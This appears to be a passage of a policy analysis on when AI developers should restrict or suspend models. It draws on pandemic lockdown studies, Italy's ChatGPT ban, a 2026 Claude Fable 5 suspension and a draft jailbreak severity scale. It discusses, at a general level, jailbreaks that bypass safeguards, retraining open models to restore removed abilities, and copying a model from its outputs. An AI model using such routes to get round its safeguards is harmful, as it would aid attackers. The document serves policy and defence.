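In Goolsbee and Syverson's data, an American county that lifted its stay-at-home order could expect to recover only a small part of its lost custom, because most of the missing customers would have stayed away anyway. If a developer withdraws a model that handles a million tasks a day, it loses about a million tasks a day, and most of them return when the model does. The developer therefore can't use the Covid-19 studies to argue that a shutdown causes little loss. School closures are the better comparison,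 because most of the people affected would have carried on if schools had stayed open.

Some of Grok's users may have stopped editing photos because they feared prosecution, and a company may drop a model after a security scare, but these exceptions are small next to a 60% fall in visits to shops.

What people lose from a restriction also depends on what they can do instead. Goolsbee and Syverson found that orders limiting restaurants and bars cut visits to them by almost 30%, relative to other businesses, and raised visits to food shops by 27%. But people didn't travel further to places with looser rules, which suggests that few evaded the orders. By contrast, a user who loses access to an AI model can switch to another in minutes without leaving home.

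### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, citing privacy and the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy until 28 April. The order wasn't a response to misuse, but it was an early test of cutting off a popular model, because Italy lost access almost overnight while neighbouring countries kept it.

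The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. In the first version of their study, which covered more than 8,000 users, Italian output fell by about 50% over the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. They also found more use of tools for getting round internet blocks, based on Google searches and on traffic through Tor, a network that hides where its users are. They concluded that people adapted quickly but lost working time while doing so.

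The 50% figure is hard to believe as a measure of what ChatGPT contributed. The chatbot was four months old, and few professional programmers are likely to have depended on it for half of their work. In a later version of the study, with more than 36,000 users, Kreitmeir and Raschky reported that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, perhaps because they had been relying on poor answers from ChatGPT. Experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks.

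Another team, led by Jeremy Bertomeu, found that Italian companies more exposed to generative AI had share returns about 9% lower during the ban than less exposed ones. That is a large difference for a four-week block that many people could evade. Investors may have feared longer restrictions, or something else may have affected the more exposed companies.

This evidence is early and comes from much weaker models. In 2023 most programmers typed questions into a chat window and copied the answers. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so losing access could interrupt far more work. Users who lose access also have many more models to switch to.

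Most of the Italians who got around the block were presumably ordinary users, so their evasion reduced the disruption the ban caused. If the authority had been trying to stop fraudsters, the same tools for hiding a user's location would have made the ban less effective. These tools work against a block on one country, but if the developer withdraws a model from everyone, users have to find a different one.

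### The suspension of June 2026

Nobody has published a measurement of the work or revenue lost during Claude Fable 5's 19-day suspension, from 12 June to 1 July, or of how many customers switched to another developer. The direct loss may have been modest, because the model had been public for only three days and Anthropic's other models stayed online. A model that companies had used for a year would have been much harder to replace.

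The available accounts are anecdotes. In *Anthropic Pulled Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the programmers' site DEV Community, a developer describes moving work to Claude Opus 4.8 without any project stalling. This account may be unreliable, because the developer claims to have used Fable 5 for six days before it disappeared, when it had been public for only three.

Some costs continued after the model came back. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints about the stricter safeguards and about planned limits on how much of their subscription users could spend on Fable 5. Those limits may have had nothing to do with the government's order, so a fall in use that July would not reliably measure the order's cost.

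Anthropic and its partners could make a better estimate from their own records. Customers on Anthropic's own platforms got Fable 5 back on 1 July, and those using it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft got it back somewhat later. Comparing similar customers in the two groups, much as Goolsbee and Syverson made comparisons across a border, would show how much work returned with the model and how much had moved elsewhere permanently.

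The suspension may also do harm that no such comparison could detect. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that foreign governments that see the United States cut off a leading model have more reason to build their own or rely on a less restrictive supplier. In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht thinks no sensible AI developer will now risk releasing a frontier model without first consulting the American government. If he is right, part of the harm will be delayed model releases, which nobody will record as an effect of the June order.

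### Defenders who lose access

Some of the people who lost access were using the models to find weaknesses in software before attackers did. According to Leicht, the government also stopped Anthropic from expanding Project Glasswing, the company's programme for giving defenders early access to Mythos models.

Corgea, a software security company, argues that such restrictions fall hardest on defenders who work in the open, because attackers don't apply for export licences and will find another route. The company has an interest in open access to good models, but its argument is sound if attackers have another route. If no attacker has a model of similar strength, a suspension stops attackers as well as defenders, and defenders lose less than it seems.

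Defenders lose more from a suspension when attackers are catching up. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If defenders have that long to use a new model before attackers can download an equally capable one, a 19-day suspension takes up 9% to 16% of that time. These percentages are rough because some defenders had been using an earlier Mythos model since April. Restoring trusted defenders' access first, as the government eventually did, avoids much of the loss.

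### Where misuse goes

A restriction prevents less harm if the people it stops can carry on elsewhere. Suppose a share *m* of them move to another model, where they do a fraction *q* of the harm they did before. The restriction then prevents 1 − *mq* of the original harm. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | Share who move (*m*) | Harm possible on the substitute (*q*) | Harm prevented |
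|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves to a model that works just as well | 100% | 100% | None |
| Most move to a somewhat weaker model | 70% | 60% | 58% |
| Everyone moves, but the substitute is far weaker | 100% | 10% | 90% |

Much of the argument over Fable 5 was about *q*. It was close to 100% for the one exploit that Anthropic reproduced on weaker models, but would be close to zero for the abilities that worried the government, because no other public model had them.

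Who runs the substitute also matters. If an attacker moves to another hosted model, its developer can detect the misuse, ban the account and warn other developers. Nobody can monitor an attacker who moves to an open-weight model on a private computer. A developer that passes a suspect request to a weaker model of its own, as Anthropic does, can still monitor the user, which it couldn't do after a complete shutdown.

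Open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. The AI Security Institute warned that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

American companies were already using Chinese open-weight models by the summer of 2026. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash gave some of its simpler work to one from Moonshot, and that the coding company Cursor used another to help build its own agent. These cases show that legitimate users can switch for at least some tasks, but they don't show that the June suspension caused these companies to switch.

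A model that is a good substitute for ordinary work can still be a poor one for an attack. Fortune's headline put Moonshot's Kimi K3 near Fable 5 in general ability, but The Decoder reported that K3 was far behind the leading American models at exploiting software vulnerabilities. So *q* was lower for hacking than the overall comparison suggests.

Kimi K3's size is another obstacle. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, far more memory than a home computer has. Most people who want to run it have to rent servers or use a hosted copy, and the companies that provide these can refuse a customer. But there are many such companies, and computers improve. Moonshot released the weights under a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, but its terms are unlikely to deter a criminal.

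### Restricting a model before its release

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to build in any restriction before release. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 24 October 2026, by removing material on cyberattacks from the model's training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model had scored 33%.

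The removal doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, so Moonshot still published a model that was much better at hacking than the one it replaced. Much of a model's hacking ability presumably comes from general programming skill, which the company had good reason to keep.

Moonshot offered the model through its own apps for eleven days before it published the weights in early November. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights were out. He also found the launch announcement unusually frank about how the company had measured and reduced a dangerous ability. A developer could use an interval like this to watch for misuse while it can still change the model or withhold the weights. Eleven days is short for that,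 since some of the attacks on Anthropic's models lasted weeks.

Someone with the right data can also restore the missing ability. Leicht points out that users of an open model can train away its guardrails and undo limits on particular abilities. Doing so for a model this large takes skill and expensive hardware, so removing an ability probably hinders a lone criminal more than a state. He suggests research into how to remove dangerous abilities so that later training can't easily restore them. Unless that research succeeds, the surest way to keep an ability out of an open model is not to publish a model that has it.

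### How long a limit on access can last

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that any limit on access to AI will keep eroding. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the main techniques for building AI systems are widely known and rivals can match a frontier model within months. To maintain a limit, a government would have to extend it to open-weight models and then to ordinary API access. Each step would burden more people who had done nothing wrong, and a single advance that made training cheaper could undo the limit.

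Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that the urgent task is to prepare for when everyone has the dangerous ability. For cyberattacks this means paying people to report vulnerabilities and helping hospitals, schools and power companies test their systems. For biology it includes screening orders for synthetic DNA. They cite the history of the internet, where programs that find software flaws faster than any human have been freely available for years and have become a standard tool for defenders. They admit that in the internet's early years teenagers could take down major websites.

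Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limits on access may help for a short time. Whether a few extra months justify the burden of a restriction depends on how quickly defenders can use them. A large software company may repair a serious flaw within days, while a hospital with old equipment may need years. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that the American government has been poor at this kind of preparation. That is a reason to press it to do better, but also a reason not to give up a working restriction on the assumption that the defences will be ready.

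The best-known precedent for the erosion of restrictions is the failure of American export controls on encryption software in the 1990s, which activists mocked by printing the code on T-shirts. Corgea compares the June order to those controls but grants that the comparison is flawed, because encryption was public mathematics and a hosted model is a service with "a real chokepoint". Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide within hours, which no government could have done with published code.

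A developer can lose that control, because attackers can steal a model's weights or use its answers to train a copy. Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable 5's outputs. If the accusation is true, limits on access to one model can also slow the arrival of its substitutes. Fable 5's safeguards might also have weakened the copy, since a model that blocks most hacking requests produces few answers that could teach another model to hack. This could explain Kimi K3's poor results on exploits, but there are other possible explanations.

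Leicht argues that governments could make a limit on access last, because advanced AI depends on scarce chips, large data centres and a small number of companies. A state can monitor all of these, and could use its own AI systems to do so. He doesn't welcome this, because it would concentrate power in the security agencies and leave outsiders unable to challenge them. A developer acting alone can close only its own service, which keeps a particular ability from users only until another hosted or open-weight model can do the same work.

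## Deciding before the evidence is in

Restricting access to a model does the most good early, before people find a substitute, but that is also when the developer knows least about the misuse. The developer may act too late if it waits for proof, but it will often cut off customers unnecessarily if it acts on every suspicion. It can make the choice easier by deciding in advance which observations will lead to which restrictions, as some governments did during the pandemic.

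### The Austin alert system

In spring 2020, scientists, health officials, hospitals and elected politicians designed a four-stage alert system for Austin, Texas, which the city adopted in May (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021, *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*). They wanted to keep hospitals from running out of room and to keep the strictest measures as short as possible.

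They first needed an early sign of a surge. Case counts rose and fell with the amount of testing, and deaths lagged by weeks. The number of patients in hospital depended partly on how long each one stayed. They chose new Covid-19 hospital admissions, averaged over seven days, as the clearest sign. Few public dashboards showed admissions, so the city had to start collecting and publishing the data.

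The table shows the thresholds that Yang and colleagues calculated in October 2020. The R values are for a population with no immunity, so the true values were somewhat lower.

| Stage | Typical measures | Admissions a day | R in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Masks and distancing recommended | Below 10 | 2.29 |
| Yellow | Mask rule, some limits on bars and indoor dining | 10 to 20 | 1.87 |
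| Orange | Mask rule, no indoor dining, small gatherings only | 20 to 120 | 1.45 |
| Red | Stay-at-home order | Above 120 | 1.02 |

To find these thresholds, Yang and colleagues simulated a year of the epidemic 300 times, with chance variations. They looked for the least burdensome set of thresholds that kept Covid-19 patients within the area's 331 intensive-care beds in at least 95% of the simulations. They assumed that a day in each stage was ten times as burdensome as a day in the stage below, so one red day counted as much as 1,000 blue ones. They also required at least two weeks in each stage to stop a city from switching back and forth every few days.

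They then compared the result with other rules in 300 fresh simulations.

| Rule | Median days in red | Chance of running out of intensive-care beds |
|---|---|---|
| Austin's four stages | 14 | 2.7% |
| Two stages only, yellow and red | 65 | 1.7% |
| Four stages, set to protect hospital beds in general | 0 | 20% |
| France's thresholds, using the share of intensive-care beds occupied | 39 | 38% |
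| Harvard thresholds, using new cases | 42 | 0% |

The two-stage rule was about as safe as Austin's but needed more than four times as many days in red, because it had no orange stage to slow the epidemic first. The French rule did worse on both measures because intensive-care beds fill late in a surge, so it reacted when many more patients were already on the way. But the comparison favours Austin's rule, because the researchers designed it for this city, this model and these two aims.

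The system soon needed changing. In October 2020 the hospitals cut their estimate of intensive-care beds for Covid-19 from 331 to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. Yang and colleagues concluded that the orange and red stages should start at lower levels. The city did not disclose this until admissions began to rise, because it feared undermining public trust.

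Austin entered the red stage on 23 December. The number of intensive-care patients peaked at just under 200 on 12 January, and the city returned to orange on 9 February. The red stage lasted 48 days, more than three times the median in the simulations, which had assumed the larger number of beds.

By late March 2021, Austin's county had recorded 73 Covid-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 in Texas as a whole and 120 in Houston's county. Yang and colleagues partly credit the alert system, which is plausible, but the places also differed in many other ways, including age and income. The narrow success in January is better evidence that the system did its main job, though one winter isn't enough to confirm a 95% guarantee.

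In an alert system, a surge in one group can also trigger restrictions on everyone. *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, an earlier Austin study of a system with only two stages, warned that an outbreak in a high-risk group, such as nursing home residents, could set off a lockdown that the rest of the city didn't need. A developer would have the same problem if it counted flagged requests, because one busy reseller could produce thousands of them.

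The developer also needs a measure of misuse comparable to hospital admissions, which depended less on testing than case counts did. The number of blocked requests is more like case counts, because it changes whenever engineers adjust a classifier. The number of separate accounts on which investigators confirm a successful bypass each week may be a better measure, although it still depends on how hard they look.

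### A severity scale for jailbreaks

In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government had no agreed way to judge how serious Amazon's finding about Claude Fable 5 was. In July Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which it is developing with its partners in Project Glasswing. It scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
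- breadth, or how many kinds of target or attack it works on
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique

The total places the jailbreak on one of five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that gives attackers no new capability goes straight to level 0, however easy it is to find or use.

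Assessors can use their discretion to raise the calculated level but never to lower it. They might raise it because a single output is extremely dangerous, because a fix is unlikely soon, or because attackers could combine the jailbreak with another known weakness. This rule is sensible for a company that loses money when it restricts its own product. But it offers less protection than it seems to, because an assessor who wants a lower level can still give lower scores on the four axes.

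Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. It imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find the flaw. In December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been severe. The same jailbreak would be at level 0 today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

A lower score could be a reason to lift a restriction, but Anthropic doesn't say who should rescore a jailbreak or how often.

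If weaker models could do nearly everything that Amazon's technique did, as Anthropic says, the finding would score at or near level 0. Officials might reasonably object that the company wrote the scale after the dispute and put its own strongest argument first. Their broader worry, that one gap in the safeguards suggests others, doesn't fit any of the four axes. An assessor could account for it only by using discretion to raise the level.

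The draft also doesn't tie its levels to particular responses, which is what made Austin's thresholds useful. Anthropic sets no deadline for a repair and no condition for lifting a restriction, but it could add both. For a level 3 jailbreak, for example, it might commit to blocking the affected kind of request within a day, and to withdrawing the whole feature if engineers had no repair within a week. It could lift the block when the repair passed an agreed test.

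### Who may act, and how quickly

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues gave an example of a complete trigger. Their threshold is evidence that someone has used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism that takes similar skills to design. The company then calls an emergency meeting and moves everyone except safety-critical customers to an older model until it has fixed the problem. The harmless organism is the better trigger because it gives a warning before anyone has the design for a weapon.

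They also discuss who should have the authority to stop a model. On Toyota's production line, any worker could halt the work by pulling a cord. In the Covid-19 vaccine trials, the company or an independent safety board could pause a trial when a participant fell ill, but regulators reviewed the decision to restart. When the danger is grave, it makes sense to let more people stop a model than restart it. But O'Brien and colleagues warn of alert fatigue, in which staff see so many false alarms that they stop paying attention.

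Governments have also started to prepare for AI emergencies. In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee issued guidelines that sort AI security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidelines divide the work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, the same phases that China uses for natural disasters and epidemics.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to carry out the first two phases. Each developer would state in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for, which test results would require action and what safeguards it would then add. The proposal is mainly preventive (the paper compares it to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes), so it is of limited help once misuse has begun.

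Zhang and colleagues describe the deadlines that Western rules set for reporting an incident. California requires developers to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours, and New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The European Union's voluntary code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. These deadlines apply to telling officials, not to restricting a model. If harmful outputs double every 3.5 days, they will be 2.7 times as frequent after five days.

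### What can be undone

Some economists who have studied how to act under this kind of uncertainty recommend acting early, while others recommend using a risky technology to learn about it. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what people can undo later.

*Epidemic responses under uncertainty* (Barnett, Buchak and Yannelis, 2023) models a government that doesn't know how contagious or deadly a virus is, how well quarantine works or how much it costs. Each of these four unknowns has two possible values, which makes 16 possible epidemics. A planner who gives all 16 equal weight starts with no quarantine, isolates about half the population by week eight and stops after about 15 weeks. A more cautious planner, who gives extra weight to the worst possibilities, isolates a quarter of the population immediately and more than 60% by about week ten, and continues for almost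 25 weeks. Deaths fall from about 1.5% of the population to between 1% and 1.25%.

Some officials drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. In March 2020 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, was reluctant to take steps that would deprive people of their livelihoods and might not help. In the model, uncertainty about the cost of quarantine favours milder measures, but uncertainty about the disease matters more because deaths are permanent, while output recovers after quarantine ends.

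That assumption fits a restaurant that reopens better than it fits one that goes bankrupt or a child who has missed months of school. Barnett and colleagues also assume that the planner never learns which of the 16 epidemics is the real one, so waiting for evidence has no value in their model.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) asked how fast an economy should adopt a technology such as AI if it might prove disastrous. In their model, people learn about the risk as time passes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and that, if so, it will take an average of two years to arrive. After two years without one, the chance has fallen to about 8%, so it makes sense to use the technology in more industries. The industries where it could do the most harm should adopt it last.

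Acemoglu and Lensman's case for adopting a new technology slowly depends on the risk that an industry will be unable to give it up after a disaster. An industry should adopt the technology when the immediate gain is larger than the expected loss from that risk. If every industry could always switch back, the expected loss would be zero, and each should adopt the technology as soon as it was better than the old one. They also find that faster improvement can justify slower adoption, because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage.

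*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes one assumption, so that people discover the harm only by using the technology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full use of an AI system brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, and that there is a 36% chance that it also does damage of 3 in each. Full use in the first period brings an expected loss of 0.08 but reveals whether the damage is real. If people can then stop, the second period brings an expected gain of 0.64, so it is worth using the system straight away. If they can't stop, full use brings an expected loss of 0.16 over the two periods. The best choice is then to start at about 44% of full use, where people still learn something about the harm.

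Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend that a regulator decide whether a developer may release a system immediately or must first try it on a limited number of users. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to approve a wider release or withdraw the system. Trials are most useful when the uncertainty is large and a release can be reversed. The regulator has to make the decision because developers don't bear all of the harm and may underestimate it.

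This works only if a small trial reveals the danger. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as an example of such a trial. But the organisations in it were using a Mythos model to protect their own systems, so the trial could reveal little about how criminals would use it. If one user in 100,000 is dangerous, a trial with 1,000 randomly chosen users has about a 1% chance of including a dangerous one. Hiring people to attack the model is a better test for misuse than giving it to a small group of ordinary customers.

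A developer can easily restrict or restore access to a hosted model, but it may not be able to undo the harm from misuse, so it has to consider the two separately. It can reasonably leave the model running while it investigates suspected spam, but the case for restricting first is much stronger if the model may be helping someone make a pathogen.

### A rule for restricting at once

A rough calculation can help with the cases in between. Suppose a developer suspects misuse, with probability p that it is real, and needs T days to find out. Real misuse would cause harm at a rate of h per day at first, and the rate would double every d days. A blanket restriction would stop a share e of the harm and cause losses of c per day.

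Adding up the harm over the investigation gives h·(d/ln 2)·(2^(T/d) − 1). The developer should therefore restrict at once, and investigate while the restriction is in force, if

p·e·h·(d/ln 2)·(2^(T/d) − 1) > c·T

The left side is the harm the restriction is expected to prevent, and the right side is the restriction's cost. The table uses invented values of 50% for p, 80% for e, $100,000 for h and $60,000 for c.

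| | 3-day investigation | 7-day investigation | 21-day investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented, no growth | $120,000 | $280,000 | $840,000 |
| Harm prevented, doubling every 14 days | $129,000 | $335,000 | $1.48 million |
| Harm prevented, doubling every 3.5 days | $164,000 | $606,000 | $12.7 million |
| Cost of the restriction | $180,000 | $420,000 | $1.26 million |

If the investigation takes three days, the developer should wait for the result in all three cases. If it takes seven, the developer should restrict at once only if the harm is growing fast. If it takes 21, the developer should restrict at once even if the harm is growing slowly. The 21-day figure for fast growth is probably far too high, because misuse would run out of new users to spread to before then.

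If daily harm is not growing, the length of the investigation does not affect the decision. Each extra day adds the same harm and the same cost, so T cancels and the rule becomes p·e·h > c. Here the restriction would prevent $40,000 of harm a day but cost $60,000 a day, so the developer should wait however long the investigation takes. This applies to a lone attacker working at a steady pace, or to imitation that has levelled off.

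Growth also reduces how much evidence a developer should require before restricting a model. If an investigation would take seven days, the developer should restrict the model at once when the probability of real harm is above 75% without growth, 63% with slow growth and 35% with fast growth. For the images that Grok posted publicly, the probability was close to 100% from the start, so an investigation could have added little.

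A developer should also check whether a narrower restriction would do. Suppose blocking only the suspicious kind of request would stop 50% of the harm and cost $5,000 a day. That would prevent an expected $25,000 of harm a day even without growth, so it is worth doing at once. The developer should then judge the blanket restriction by the additional 30% of harm it would stop. With fast growth and a seven-day investigation, it would prevent a further $227,000 of harm but cost a further $385,000, so it is no longer worthwhile, although it looked so in the table.

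The rule assumes that an investigation takes the same time with or without a restriction, but a complete shutdown may slow it down because investigators would have no activity to observe.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule does not account for a single catastrophe. Suppose that real misuse has a one in 10,000 chance each day of causing a disaster that costs $10 billion. This adds $1 million a day to the expected harm, and the developer should restrict at once even without growth. If the chance is one in a million, it adds only $10,000 a day and doesn't change the decision. Nobody can reliably tell these two chances apart, so for the most serious dangers a developer does better to decide beforehand what it will always block.

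That kind of caution needs a limit, or someone could justify any shutdown by imagining a bad enough disaster. Barnett and colleagues let their cautious planner give extra weight only to possibilities that the available data couldn't clearly rule out. A developer could similarly require some evidence that its model has the dangerous ability, such as a result from its own tests, before treating the worst case as a reason to act.

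The rule also leaves out displacement. If misuse moves to a somewhat weaker model, a restriction might prevent only 58% of the original harm, as in the earlier example. The benefit in the fast-growing seven-day case would then fall from $606,000 to about $351,000. That is less than the $420,000 cost, so the developer should wait.

False alarms do harm that outlasts the restriction. At a probability of 50%, half of such restrictions will prove unnecessary. If each of those drives away business worth $500,000, the expected cost of restricting in the same case rises to $670,000, which again makes waiting the better choice. Customers and officials may also take the next warning less seriously.

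Announcing the rules in advance can protect some of this trust. Austin published its thresholds and daily admissions on a public dashboard, so residents could see when a stricter stage was approaching. A developer can't copy this completely, because attackers who knew the exact thresholds could try to stay just below them. The developer could instead publish the levels and the response to each, and give the exact thresholds only to outside auditors, who could check that it had kept to them.
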